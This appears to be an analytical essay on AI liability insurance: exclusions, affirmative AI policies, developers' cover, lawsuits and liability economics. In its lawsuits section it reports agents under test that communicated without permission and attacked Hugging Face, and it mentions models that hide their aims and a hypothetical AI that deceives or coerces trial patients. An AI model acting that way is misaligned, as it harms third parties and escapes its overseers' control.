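Insurance that covers cyber losses without mentioning them is called *silent cyber*, while cover that names them is called *affirmative*. The price of an affirmative policy reflects at least a rough estimate of cyber risk, but the price of silent cover usually reflects none. Customers may therefore have had free cyber cover without knowing it, and insurers may have taken on a risk they would have refused. In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

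The arguments continued after insurers named the risk. In 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers that, from March 2023, separate cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The Lloyd's Market Association had already published model clauses for such exclusions. Applying them depends on identifying the attacker, which governments may take months to do or never do publicly.

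Disagreement about the exclusion can prevent a sale even when both parties agree on the risk of an attack. Suppose a company and an insurer both see a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss from a major attack. The insurer thinks the exclusion would apply to one such attack in ten, so it expects to pay $90,000 a year and adds a 30% loading, for a premium of $117,000. The company fears that the insurer would invoke the exclusion half the time, so it expects to receive $50,000 a year. It would pay at most $75,000, which includes a 50% markup for risk.

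### Did insurers' demands reduce losses?

The best evidence that insurers improved security is the spread of *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with making it standard. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers now also agree on requiring software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Many insurers scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Insurers have also partnered with cloud providers (Woods and Wolff, 2024), which already hold much of the information insurers need.

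An insurer's requirement, like a discount, can lead a company to adopt a safeguard it doubts. Suppose multi-factor authentication costs a company $20,000 a year, and its managers think it prevents only $5,000 of losses. They won't adopt it just to prevent those losses. But they will adopt it if they need cyber cover to keep a client worth $100,000 a year in profit and no insurer will cover them without it.

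Schwarcz and Wolff believe that insurers did little to strengthen security overall. A company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers also have trouble learning from their own claims. After an attack, they often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and the lawyers may not want a record of which safeguards were missing, because plaintiffs could use it in court. Trout agrees that this happens and that it can keep even the victim from learning what went wrong.

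Trout points out that loss ratios are under control again, which shows that insurers can price their customers' combined risk, but not that those customers are safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $67 million in claims has a loss ratio of 67%. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 33.5%.

Insurance could even have made some attacks more profitable, since a criminal can demand a larger ransom from a victim whose insurer will pay it. When one company improves its security, the attacker may move on to another, so insured companies could suffer fewer attacks than uninsured ones without any fall in the total number of attacks.

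Insurers probably spread a few safeguards that experts already recommended, mostly after ransomware had cost them a great deal of money, but there is little evidence that they did much more. In a May 2026 article in Tufts Now, Wolff gives a milder account than before, in which insurers offered better cover and security advice as data accumulated. Wolff also notes that regulators became more active after an attack on a major US oil pipeline, which makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement was due to insurers.

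### Will AI insurance repeat the failure?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI, for four main reasons. Trout disputes some of them and accepts others.

The first problem is a shortage of data. Companies seldom have to report AI failures and have good reason to hide them, and the incidents that become public may be a poor guide to the next generation of models. Trout replies that every new risk starts without a claims record, and that testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. The comparison is encouraging, but reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do, so a good estimate stayed useful for decades.

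Insurers would also struggle to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. Few insurers employ people who can audit an AI system, and brokers and customers would press them to keep inspections light, as happened in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect premiums to depend mainly on a company's revenue and industry, which would give companies no reason to spend more on safety. Trout hopes the methods cyber insurers have recently adopted will help, and argues that even crude prices discourage companies from taking on too much risky business.

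If an insurer charges 0.5% of AI revenue, a company with $50 million in AI revenue pays $250,000, and doubling that revenue would add another $250,000. Spending $100,000 on a safety programme would not lower the premium. Crude prices can therefore restrain a baseline optimist that wants to deploy its models too widely, but they give a company that doubts the value of precautions no reason to take them.

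Even an insurer that could inspect everything might not know what to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safe beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Trout cites multi-factor authentication as proof that insurers can find lasting safeguards in a fast-changing field, but security experts understood it long before insurers required it. Insurers can spread a known remedy much more easily than they can discover one, and the most serious AI risks may not have a remedy yet.

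The two sides agree most about catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude the largest AI losses or limit how much cover they sell, because so many companies rely on a few models. Trout expects the same if nobody intervenes, and proposes that developers form a mutual insurer. They disagree about what an insurer would do if it covered such losses. Trout thinks the risk of a ruinous loss would make it study the danger and inspect its customers closely, as nuclear insurers do. Cyber insurers have also invested in catastrophe models, but they have protected themselves largely through exclusions and low limits.

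AI differs from cyber risk in ways that could make it easier or harder for insurers to make firms safer. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many AI failures are accidents, and an accident does not adapt to a company's defences as a criminal does. However, AI losses are spread across many kinds of insurance, while most cyber cover is now in separate policies, which lets insurers build expertise in one place.

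Schwarcz and Wolff, like Trout, want governments to make companies disclose more about AI risks. Schwarcz and Wolff think mandatory reports, audits and tests would improve safety more than liability would. Trout thinks disclosure would make insurance work, because insurers gain less from hiring lawyers to hide a failure that the company has to report anyway. In cybersecurity, Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, ten years after the government had asked how insurers could help.

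## The market for AI liability cover

AI liability insurance is developing the way cyber insurance did, but faster. Many businesses still have silent cover for AI losses under older policies. Insurers are adding exclusions to those policies, while a few specialists sell affirmative cover. The largest developers have some insurance but would have to pay most of a very large loss themselves.

Insurers may offer little cover because they think losses are likely, because they are unsure of the probability, because one flaw could cause thousands of claims, or because they cannot predict how courts will rule. Developers may also be too optimistic to pay what insurers ask. Insurers' behavior gives some evidence of which explanation is right. For example, an insurer that simply expects more losses should raise its price, while one that cannot estimate them may refuse to sell.

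### Silent cover

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them. Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of the risk from AI agents still falls under such policies. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so insurers' silent exposure has probably grown quickly too.

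Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A business's view of AI risk therefore does not affect whether it has silent cover. Disagreement matters only when the insurer excludes AI losses or asks for more money to cover them.

A new exclusion does not remove cover that insurers have already sold. The standard general liability form covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. If a faulty AI system injures a customer in 2025 and the customer sues in 2027, an exclusion added in 2026 does not apply. Insurers could therefore face AI claims under old policies for years after they stop offering the cover.

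### The new exclusions

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office added three optional exclusions for generative AI to its standard forms. Jergler (2026) lists them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
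| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. All three forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI. The definition in CG 40 47 includes any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code.

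An insurer's choice of form may show what worries it. An insurer that fears court rulings on defamation by chatbots could use CG 40 48 and continue to cover physical injuries, while one that doubts it can estimate any AI loss would prefer CG 40 47. Few of these choices are known yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding, and that nobody would know how widely they used the forms until policies came up for renewal.

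W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion. According to CSIS, it removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a client sued an accountant over bad advice and alleged that a chatbot wrote it, the insurer could refuse to defend the accountant or pay the claim, even if the accountant had never used a chatbot.

Berkley's broad exclusion looks like the choice of an insurer that can't tell dangerous uses of AI from safe ones and finds it cheaper to exclude them all than to investigate each customer. Fear of many claims at once does not explain the breadth, because the wording also excludes an accountant's mistake with a tool that nobody else uses, which would lead to a single claim.

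Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax are also among the more than 60 insurers that have filed AI exclusions. AIG has filed one too. It told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time" but has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion. AIG seems to expect more losses but to be unsure how many, because an insurer confident that AI cover would lose money would exclude it now. An approved exclusion lets AIG watch the claims and start excluding AI when policies next renew.

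Other evidence suggests that insurers lack good estimates. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and reported that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". CSIS also points to the range of past losses, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The difficulty is somewhat smaller than this range implies, because an insurer can price chatbot errors and copyright claims separately.

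AI exclusions in policies for architects and engineers are better evidence that some insurers expect frequent losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these insurers cite research in which AI tools gave false answers 20% to 33% of the time in some tests and 58% to 88% in others. Correlated losses are an unlikely reason for these exclusions, since one architect's faulty drawing seldom harms another architect's client. But the research tested older models, mostly on legal questions, and an architect who checks every drawing could reasonably think the insurer's estimate too high.

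Some insurers cap what they pay for AI losses at a small part of the policy's limit, instead of excluding those losses. A $10 million policy might pay at most $500,000 for a loss caused by AI. An insurer that disagrees with its customers mainly about large losses would probably offer this kind of policy.

### Policies that name AI

The affirmative products differ in what they cover and in how their sellers judge the risk.

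| Seller | What the policy covers | How the seller judges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than its maker promised | Its own evaluation of the model |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, including false answers | Experience from more than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Thousands of simulated attacks and an audit against its own standard |
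| Testudo | Liability for businesses that use AI | Data on AI lawsuits |
| Apollo, at Lloyd's | Liability for autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars | Not described publicly in detail |

Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers pay the claims. Chaucer and Axis Capital back Armilla's policies, and Beazley backs AIUC's. In June 2026, the specialist insurer CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products.

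The market for dedicated AI liability cover is still tiny. In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve calls total premiums "immaterial". The sellers do not seem to publish their prices, so outsiders can't tell how likely these insurers think a loss is. Technology companies can more easily buy ordinary errors and omissions cover with an AI clause added. Insurers price that cover by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without testing the AI, much as Schwarcz and Wolff predicted.

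Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018, longer than the others. Suppose a company promises lenders that its mortgage-screening tool will be right 95% of the time, and an agreed test later finds that it is right only 90% of the time. Munich Re pays the compensation the company owes the lenders. No court has to decide who was at fault, and both sides can check the accuracy figure. The fact that Munich Re has sold this cover for so long suggests that insurers are more willing to cover AI when they can measure failure and don't depend on a judge. It doesn't show which of these matters more, because the product has both features.

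Most liability losses are harder to predict from tests. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership, warned that without suitable tests insurers end up "pricing uncertainty rather than risk". Proeve also says insurers have a reason not to examine a customer's system too closely. If they find a weakness and do nothing, the customer may later sue them. Customers are also reluctant to share internal data, because the insurer could use it to dispute a claim.

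Businesses appear to want the cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers may need to charge more than that. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for liability insurance and would pay another $10,000 to cover AI. An insurer that expects AI to add $20,000 in claims and applies a 30% loading would charge $26,000, so they could not agree on a price. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

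### Which threats insurers cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They used security catalogues current to May 2026 to list 55 threats, such as false answers, biased decisions and deepfake fraud. They compared these with 26 insurance items, made up of 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public documents and news reports, then resolved their disagreements.

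A pair counted as insured if the seller's public description named the threat or was broad enough to include it. It counted as silent if payment would depend on disputed wording or if the only evidence was a single press report. About two thirds of the pairs had no public position, and the table shows the rest.

| Position | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
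| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures make cover look more widely available than it is. The coders relied on marketing descriptions, and Leung and colleagues call the insured share an upper bound. More than half of the 26 items are AI products, and each pair counts equally regardless of the money involved. AIUC's policy alone accounts for 44 insured pairs. The standard US exclusions, which any insurer using those forms can adopt, account for only three excluded pairs because the coders read them narrowly. If the coders had read them as broadly as Berkley's main exclusion, which accounts for 39, the excluded total would rise from 91 to 127 and the insured share would fall to about half.

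A Geneva Association table comparing 14 types of AI risk with eight ordinary types of business insurance gives nearly the opposite impression. According to CSIS, cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. But many of those 90 exclusions have little to do with AI. A policy for employment claims, for example, would not pay for patent infringement whether or not AI was involved. The table also leaves out specialised AI products.

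The map is more useful for comparing coverage across threats. Nine products cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover false answers, but none covers the combined losses when a widely used model fails and many insurers receive claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of outside model providers for now, which would leave a business uninsured for a fault it did not cause and could not fix.

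This pattern fits the fear of correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI risk at the broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. However, the gap in cover is partly a matter of definition, because an ordinary policy covers only one company's losses. It would be better evidence of this fear if an insurer covered a business's own model but refused the same cover when the business rented a popular one.

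### What the developers have bought

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged through Aon. That would pay less than a third of the $1 billion loss in the earlier examples. It is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks a very large company can assemble, so a shortage of money across the insurance industry cannot explain the limit.

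Kalinich has said that insurers do not yet offer enough capacity (the amount of money they are willing to put at risk) for model providers. Aon arranged OpenAI's cover, so Kalinich is well placed to know what insurers would offer, although brokers earn more when insurers sell more cover. The statement suggests that supply limited OpenAI's purchase, but it is unclear whether insurers refused to sell more or offered it only at prices that OpenAI rejected.

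The limit on Anthropic's liability cover does not appear to be public. According to CSIS, the money for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement came from the company's own balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have contributed something. Even a policy as large as OpenAI's would have left Anthropic with at least $1.2 billion to pay.

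Both developers have reportedly considered forming captives, which Microsoft, Meta and Google have used for some cyber and online liability risks. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Forming a captive is weak evidence of what a developer believes. A developer that expects large losses may form one because outside insurers won't sell it enough cover, but so may a developer that expects small losses and doesn't want to pay a premium based on the insurer's higher estimate. Setting aside money for settlements suggests more worry, at least about lawsuits that have already begun.

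### What developers promise their customers

A developer can also take on or avoid risk through its contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers' terms are similar. If a business pays $2 million a year for a model and loses $30 million because of an error, it can recover at most $2 million and must bear the rest itself.

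A very optimistic developer could make money by offering more protection. If it put the yearly chance of such an error at 0.5%, it would expect to pay $140,000 a year to cover the customer's remaining $28 million. A customer that put the chance at 2% would pay up to $560,000 a year for that cover. Standard terms don't include this offer, which seems to be evidence that developers aren't so optimistic about errors. But even an optimistic developer might not make the offer, for fear that one flaw would affect many customers. If it affected 1,000 of them, the developer would owe $28 billion.

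Copyright is different because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to *indemnify* business customers, which means covering their costs if they are sued over intellectual property. An indemnity works like insurance without a separate premium. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus also discloses indemnities with no upper limit.

The developers may have accepted this risk because they expect to win in court. They also know better than their customers what data they used, and a customer afraid of lawsuits may not buy the product. A developer that makes an unlimited promise must expect the sales to be worth more than the losses, but the promise doesn't show how large it expects those losses to be.

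The contracts leave most other risks with businesses that use AI, and many of these businesses have no specialised cover. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that small and medium-sized companies in particular bear liability that neither the developer nor larger customers will accept. A hospital or employer may therefore depend on its existing silent cover while its insurer is preparing to exclude AI.

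### Lawsuits and break-ins that may become claims

Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. Most of the largest cases against developers are still undecided. OpenAI's policies are confidential, so the last column of the table relies on the usual terms of liability insurance.

| Who is suing | Main allegation | What an insurer might dispute |
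|---|---|---|
| News publishers, against OpenAI and Microsoft | The companies used their articles without permission | Whether managers knew they were infringing copyright |
| Parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, against OpenAI | Long conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the death | Whether an AI exclusion applied at the time |
| Texas and a group of eight other states, against OpenAI | ChatGPT harmed residents | Whether the policy pays penalties |
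| California, against OpenAI | OpenAI's models attacked other companies | Whether OpenAI should have expected the attacks |
| Job applicants, against the software company Workday | Its hiring software discriminated against them | Whether employment cover includes a software supplier |

The publishers' case shows how much a developer may know that its insurer does not. *OpenAI, Microsoft Execs' Quotes Threaten AI Copyright Defense, News Outlets Argue* (Brittain, 2026) describes court filings that quote executives privately calling their products substitutes for journalism. When US courts decide whether copying was fair use, they consider whether the copy competes with the original, so these remarks could weaken the companies' defence. An insurer that had not seen them might have thought the companies more likely to win. If the companies took the remarks seriously, the gap between their estimate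 and the insurer's came from private information rather than genuine disagreement.

States have become some of OpenAI's main opponents. In June, Insurance Journal reported that a coalition of states had opened a wide investigation of the company (*OpenAI Under Investigation by Group of State Attorneys General, Source Says*, 2026). In October, Novak Jones reported the group's lawsuits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026). Texas also sued within two weeks, accusing the company of deceiving and harming Texans (Klibanoff, *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026).

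These cases could cost OpenAI a great deal and its insurers much less. States often seek civil penalties and court orders as well as compensation, but standard liability policies cover only damages. The insurer's duty to defend also usually begins with a lawsuit, so OpenAI probably has to pay for lawyers during an investigation. More government action is therefore a better reason for developers to set money aside than for insurers to raise premiums.

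California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a new kind of accident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. The state sued in November over attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, accusing OpenAI of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*).

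The break-in shows that copies of an AI system may not fail independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had a separate 1% chance of attacking, about 12 would have done so, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to attack. An insurer that covers many users of the same model has good reason to worry about such shared failures. But these agents were communicating during one company's test, so the case doesn't show how often agents at unrelated businesses would misbehave together.

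The legal questions are just as difficult. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured expected or intended. OpenAI presumably did not intend the attack, though its agents acted deliberately. An insurer might still argue that a company testing hacking skills should have expected harm. A court would also have to decide whether 700 agents caused one accident or many, which determines how many times the insurer's limit and OpenAI's deductible apply.

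Court decisions could show how much unclear law contributes to the shortage of cover. If insurers sold more cover after a ruling against a developer because the rules were now clear, legal uncertainty would have been an important obstacle. If they sold more only after a developer won, they were probably more worried about developers losing in court.

### Too little supply or too little demand?

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In it, the company warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic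 IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

A lack of capacity is a different problem from a lack of expertise. A $100 billion disaster would exceed the $20 billion that Trout thinks any company can assemble. More research would not supply the rest, even if it led Anthropic and every insurer to agree on the disaster's probability. A lack of expertise creates ambiguity, meaning that insurers can't estimate the risk well. Better tests could reduce that ambiguity and might persuade insurers to offer more of the money they already have.

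Anthropic warned investors that it might cause enormous harm, that its cover might be too small and that insurers might be unable to provide enough. An optimistic developer would have little cover because it saw little to insure, so the warning fits a lack of supply better than it fits optimism. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the prospectus, including models that hide their aims and act without human control.

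However, a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every serious risk, so its managers could approve this warning even if they thought a disaster very unlikely. Readers also disagree about how alarming the prospectus is. Nolan suggests that its risk warnings may be the wildest any company has published before selling shares, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company. The prospectus also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, but this is weak evidence about harm from AI because a company about to sell shares faces more shareholder lawsuits anyway.

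Anthropic's wealth could also explain why it has little cover, at least for losses it could survive. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That could pay for the copyright settlement about 87 times, though Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A $300 million policy would add only about 0.2% to the money available after a loss, so Anthropic might refuse a policy with a 30% loading even if it accepted the insurer's estimate of the risk.

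The evidence suggests that developers lack cover for a catastrophe because insurers don't offer it, rather than because developers are optimistic, since no policy of the necessary size exists for them to reject. The reason is much less clear for a $1 billion loss. Insurers may refuse to sell that much cover or ask too high a price, or developers may not want it. The exclusions suggest that many insurers would rather avoid AI than charge more for it, which fits a concern about ambiguous or correlated risks better than a simple belief that losses are likely. But most of those exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, and insurers may treat the few large developers differently.

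Records of rejected offers would help distinguish these explanations. If insurers had offered OpenAI $1 billion of cover for $26 million and it had declined, optimism or indifference to risk would be the likely reason. If no insurer had named a price, the problem would be supply. If insurers then made offers after seeing the developer's confidential test results, that would suggest missing information had held them back. If only insurers with few customers using OpenAI's models made offers, correlated losses would be the more likely obstacle. Brokers such as Aon probably have some of these records, but they have little reason to publish them.

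## Liability rules and insurance mandates when beliefs differ

Legislators can respond to the shortage of AI liability cover by changing what developers owe for harm or by requiring them to insure. Either way, they must decide whose estimate of the risk should guide a developer's spending on safety. Franzoni approaches this by asking which liability rule a potential injurer and its potential victims would choose together if they reasonably disagreed about the risk.

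### Strict liability, negligence and the two sides' beliefs

Under strict liability, a developer chooses how careful to be based on its own beliefs about the risk. Under negligence, a developer that meets the legal standard of care pays nothing, and the victims bear the loss. Franzoni argues that courts should therefore base that standard on victims' beliefs about the risk.

In the earlier example, the developer thinks a $6 million safety measure cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.3%. If the victims share the insurer's view, they think it cuts the chance from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the developer skips the measure because it expects the measure to reduce its damages by only $2 million. The victims expect the measure to prevent $10 million of harm, which is more than it costs, so a court that followed their beliefs would require it.

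This developer would skip it even then, because meeting the standard costs $6 million and the developer expects to pay only $5 million in damages for ignoring it. Franzoni notes that this can happen when an injurer thinks harm is unlikely and precautions achieve little, and shows that strict liability is the better rule in such cases anyway.

The better rule depends on whether the developer or the victims think harm is more likely. If the victims put the chance of harm at 2% and the developer puts it at 0.5%, moving one dollar of the loss from the victims to the developer reduces the victims' expected loss by two cents and costs the developer half a cent. Both can gain from strict liability when the developer is more optimistic in this way. If the developer instead put the chance at 3%, the same dollar would cost it three cents, and negligence would be better.

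In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought a large AI disaster much more likely than the public did. If developers share the experts' view, Franzoni's result favours negligence, which would leave the public with the losses from such a disaster as long as developers met the standard. But the model assumes that victims have weighed the evidence and would knowingly accept the risk, and few members of the public have done that for AI.

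### Why damages might exceed the harm

Let *h* be the harm, *d* the damages, *x* the level of precaution and *c*(*x*) its cost. The developer's probability of harm is *p*₁(*x*), and *p*₂(*x*) is now the victims'. Franzoni adds up what both sides expect to lose under strict liability and calls the total social loss:

*SL* = *c*(*x*) + *p*₂(*x*) × *h* + [*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*)] × *d*.

If the two sides agreed on the probability, the last term would be zero, because damages would only move money from one to the other. When damages rise, social loss changes by

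d*SL*/d*d* = *p*₂′(*x*) × (d*x*/d*d*) × (*h* − *d*) + [*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*)].

The first part reflects the extra care that higher damages produce. It reduces social loss while damages are below the harm and is zero when they equal it. The second part is negative whenever the developer is the optimist. Raising damages slightly above the harm therefore reduces social loss, so the best damages are above the harm. For a pessimistic developer, the best damages are below the harm, though a negligence rule is better still.

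Franzoni compares the extra damages to a lottery ticket that is worth more to the victims than it costs the developer. They are justified when victims and the developer disagree about how likely harm is, not about how well precautions work. If both put the chance at 2% and disagreed only about what further testing would achieve, damages should equal the harm.

The developer believes the $6 million measure would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, so it would adopt the measure only if damages were at least $3 billion, three times the harm.

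| Damages | Uses the measure | Developer expects to spend | Victims expect to gain | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | No | $5.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| $2 billion | No | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | −$10.0 million |
| $2.9 billion | No | $14.5 million | $38.0 million | −$23.5 million |
| $3 billion | Yes | $15.0 million | $20.0 million | −$5.0 million |

A negative social loss means the two sides together expect a net gain. By this criterion, damages of $2.9 billion are better than $3 billion, although they produce no extra safety. Victims who would receive $3 billion for $1 billion of harm expect to profit from an accident, which the safety measure makes less likely. Triple damages would get the safety measure adopted, but Franzoni's argument for high damages does not support adopting it.

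The argument also depends on conditions that AI rarely meets. Money must be able to compensate for the harm, which it can't do for a death. The developer must also be able to pay the damages. A start-up with $200 million would ignore the difference between $1 billion and $3 billion of damages because it could pay neither. A court would have to know what both sides believe, but the developer could lower its damages by pretending to be worried. Franzoni assumes that beliefs are known and can't be manipulated.

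Franzoni also expects that if customers are warier of a product than its maker is, competing firms will prefer a rule that promises customers more than their losses, because the promise attracts buyers and the firm expects it to cost little. AI developers' standard terms instead promise less than the customer's losses, perhaps because developers fear thousands of claims from one flaw.

The best liability rule also depends on the cost of insurance. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, studies risk-averse parties who agree about the risk but must pay a loading, a charge above the expected loss, to insure against it. In his model, courts should count victims' savings on their own insurance as a benefit of precaution. With a 30% loading, a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm is worth $13 million, so the negligence standard should be stricter.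 Under strict liability, damages should be below the harm if victims can insure more cheaply than injurers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the cost of insuring them rises by more than the added safety is worth.

### When an agreement is only a bet

Economists usually approve of a change that everyone expects to benefit from. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that this standard approves too many changes when people disagree about probabilities. In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. They bet a dollar each and both expect to gain, but no single probability would make the bet attractive to both.

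In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would lose $1 million if it failed and make $10 million if it succeeded. She gives it a 90% chance of success but can't tolerate the risk. Barry, an investor, gives it only a 30% chance but doesn't mind risk, so he funds it in exchange for half the profit. They disagree as much as Ann and Bill do, but both would still want the deal if Barry came to share Agnes's estimate.

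Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Everyone must still prefer the change given their own beliefs, but there must also be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would lead them all to prefer the change. Ordinary liability insurance usually passes this test because it moves risk from a risk-averse company to an insurer that can bear it.

Doubling the developer's damages from $1 billion to $2 billion would not make both sides better off in expectation, whatever probability they might share. The developer takes no extra precautions, so one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

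Tripling damages can pass the no-betting test. Suppose the victims are customers who pay the developer $18 million more for its product in return for a promise of $3 billion in damages if they are harmed. By their own estimates, the developer gains $8 million and the customers gain $2 million. If both believed that the safety measure cut the risk from 2% to 1%, each would still gain $2 million, because the measure would prevent $10 million of expected harm for $6 million. The test therefore favours damages of $3 billion, the level at which the developer takes the measure and makes customers safer.

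Franzoni finds that most of the model's recommendations pass the test, but very large damages can fail it by causing too much spending on precautions. Even if everyone believed that harm was certain without the extra spending, there is a limit to what that spending could be worth. For a $1 billion harm that victims think would still have a 1% chance after the spending, the limit is $990 million, which is so high that the test offers little protection against waste.

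Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who are unsure of their probabilities. The test also fits strangers badly, because a passer-by injured by someone else's AI agent never had the chance to pay for a promise of compensation, so the agreement being tested is hypothetical.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives a different reason for making developers pay more than the cost of the harm they cause. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards can't deter developers from risking such disasters, so Weil would have courts charge them for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases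 that show the same kind of failure.

One example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will pursue its task by dishonest means, and its makers could not have been sure that it would do so only on this scale. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a plaintiff's punitive award is

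*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is its average over all compensable injuries.

If *N* is $900 million and *C*ₜ is $100 million, a patient who lost $1 million would receive another $9 million. That extra award would be $4.5 million if precautions against the patient's injury did only half as much as average to prevent a catastrophe. A developer that left the larger danger alone couldn't reduce the total by preventing embarrassing small accidents, unless it prevented all of them.

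Weil also considers a system that created a one in a million chance of human extinction. The developer would owe a millionth of the value of humanity. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the developer would owe $80 billion, four times the most insurance Trout thinks any company can assemble.

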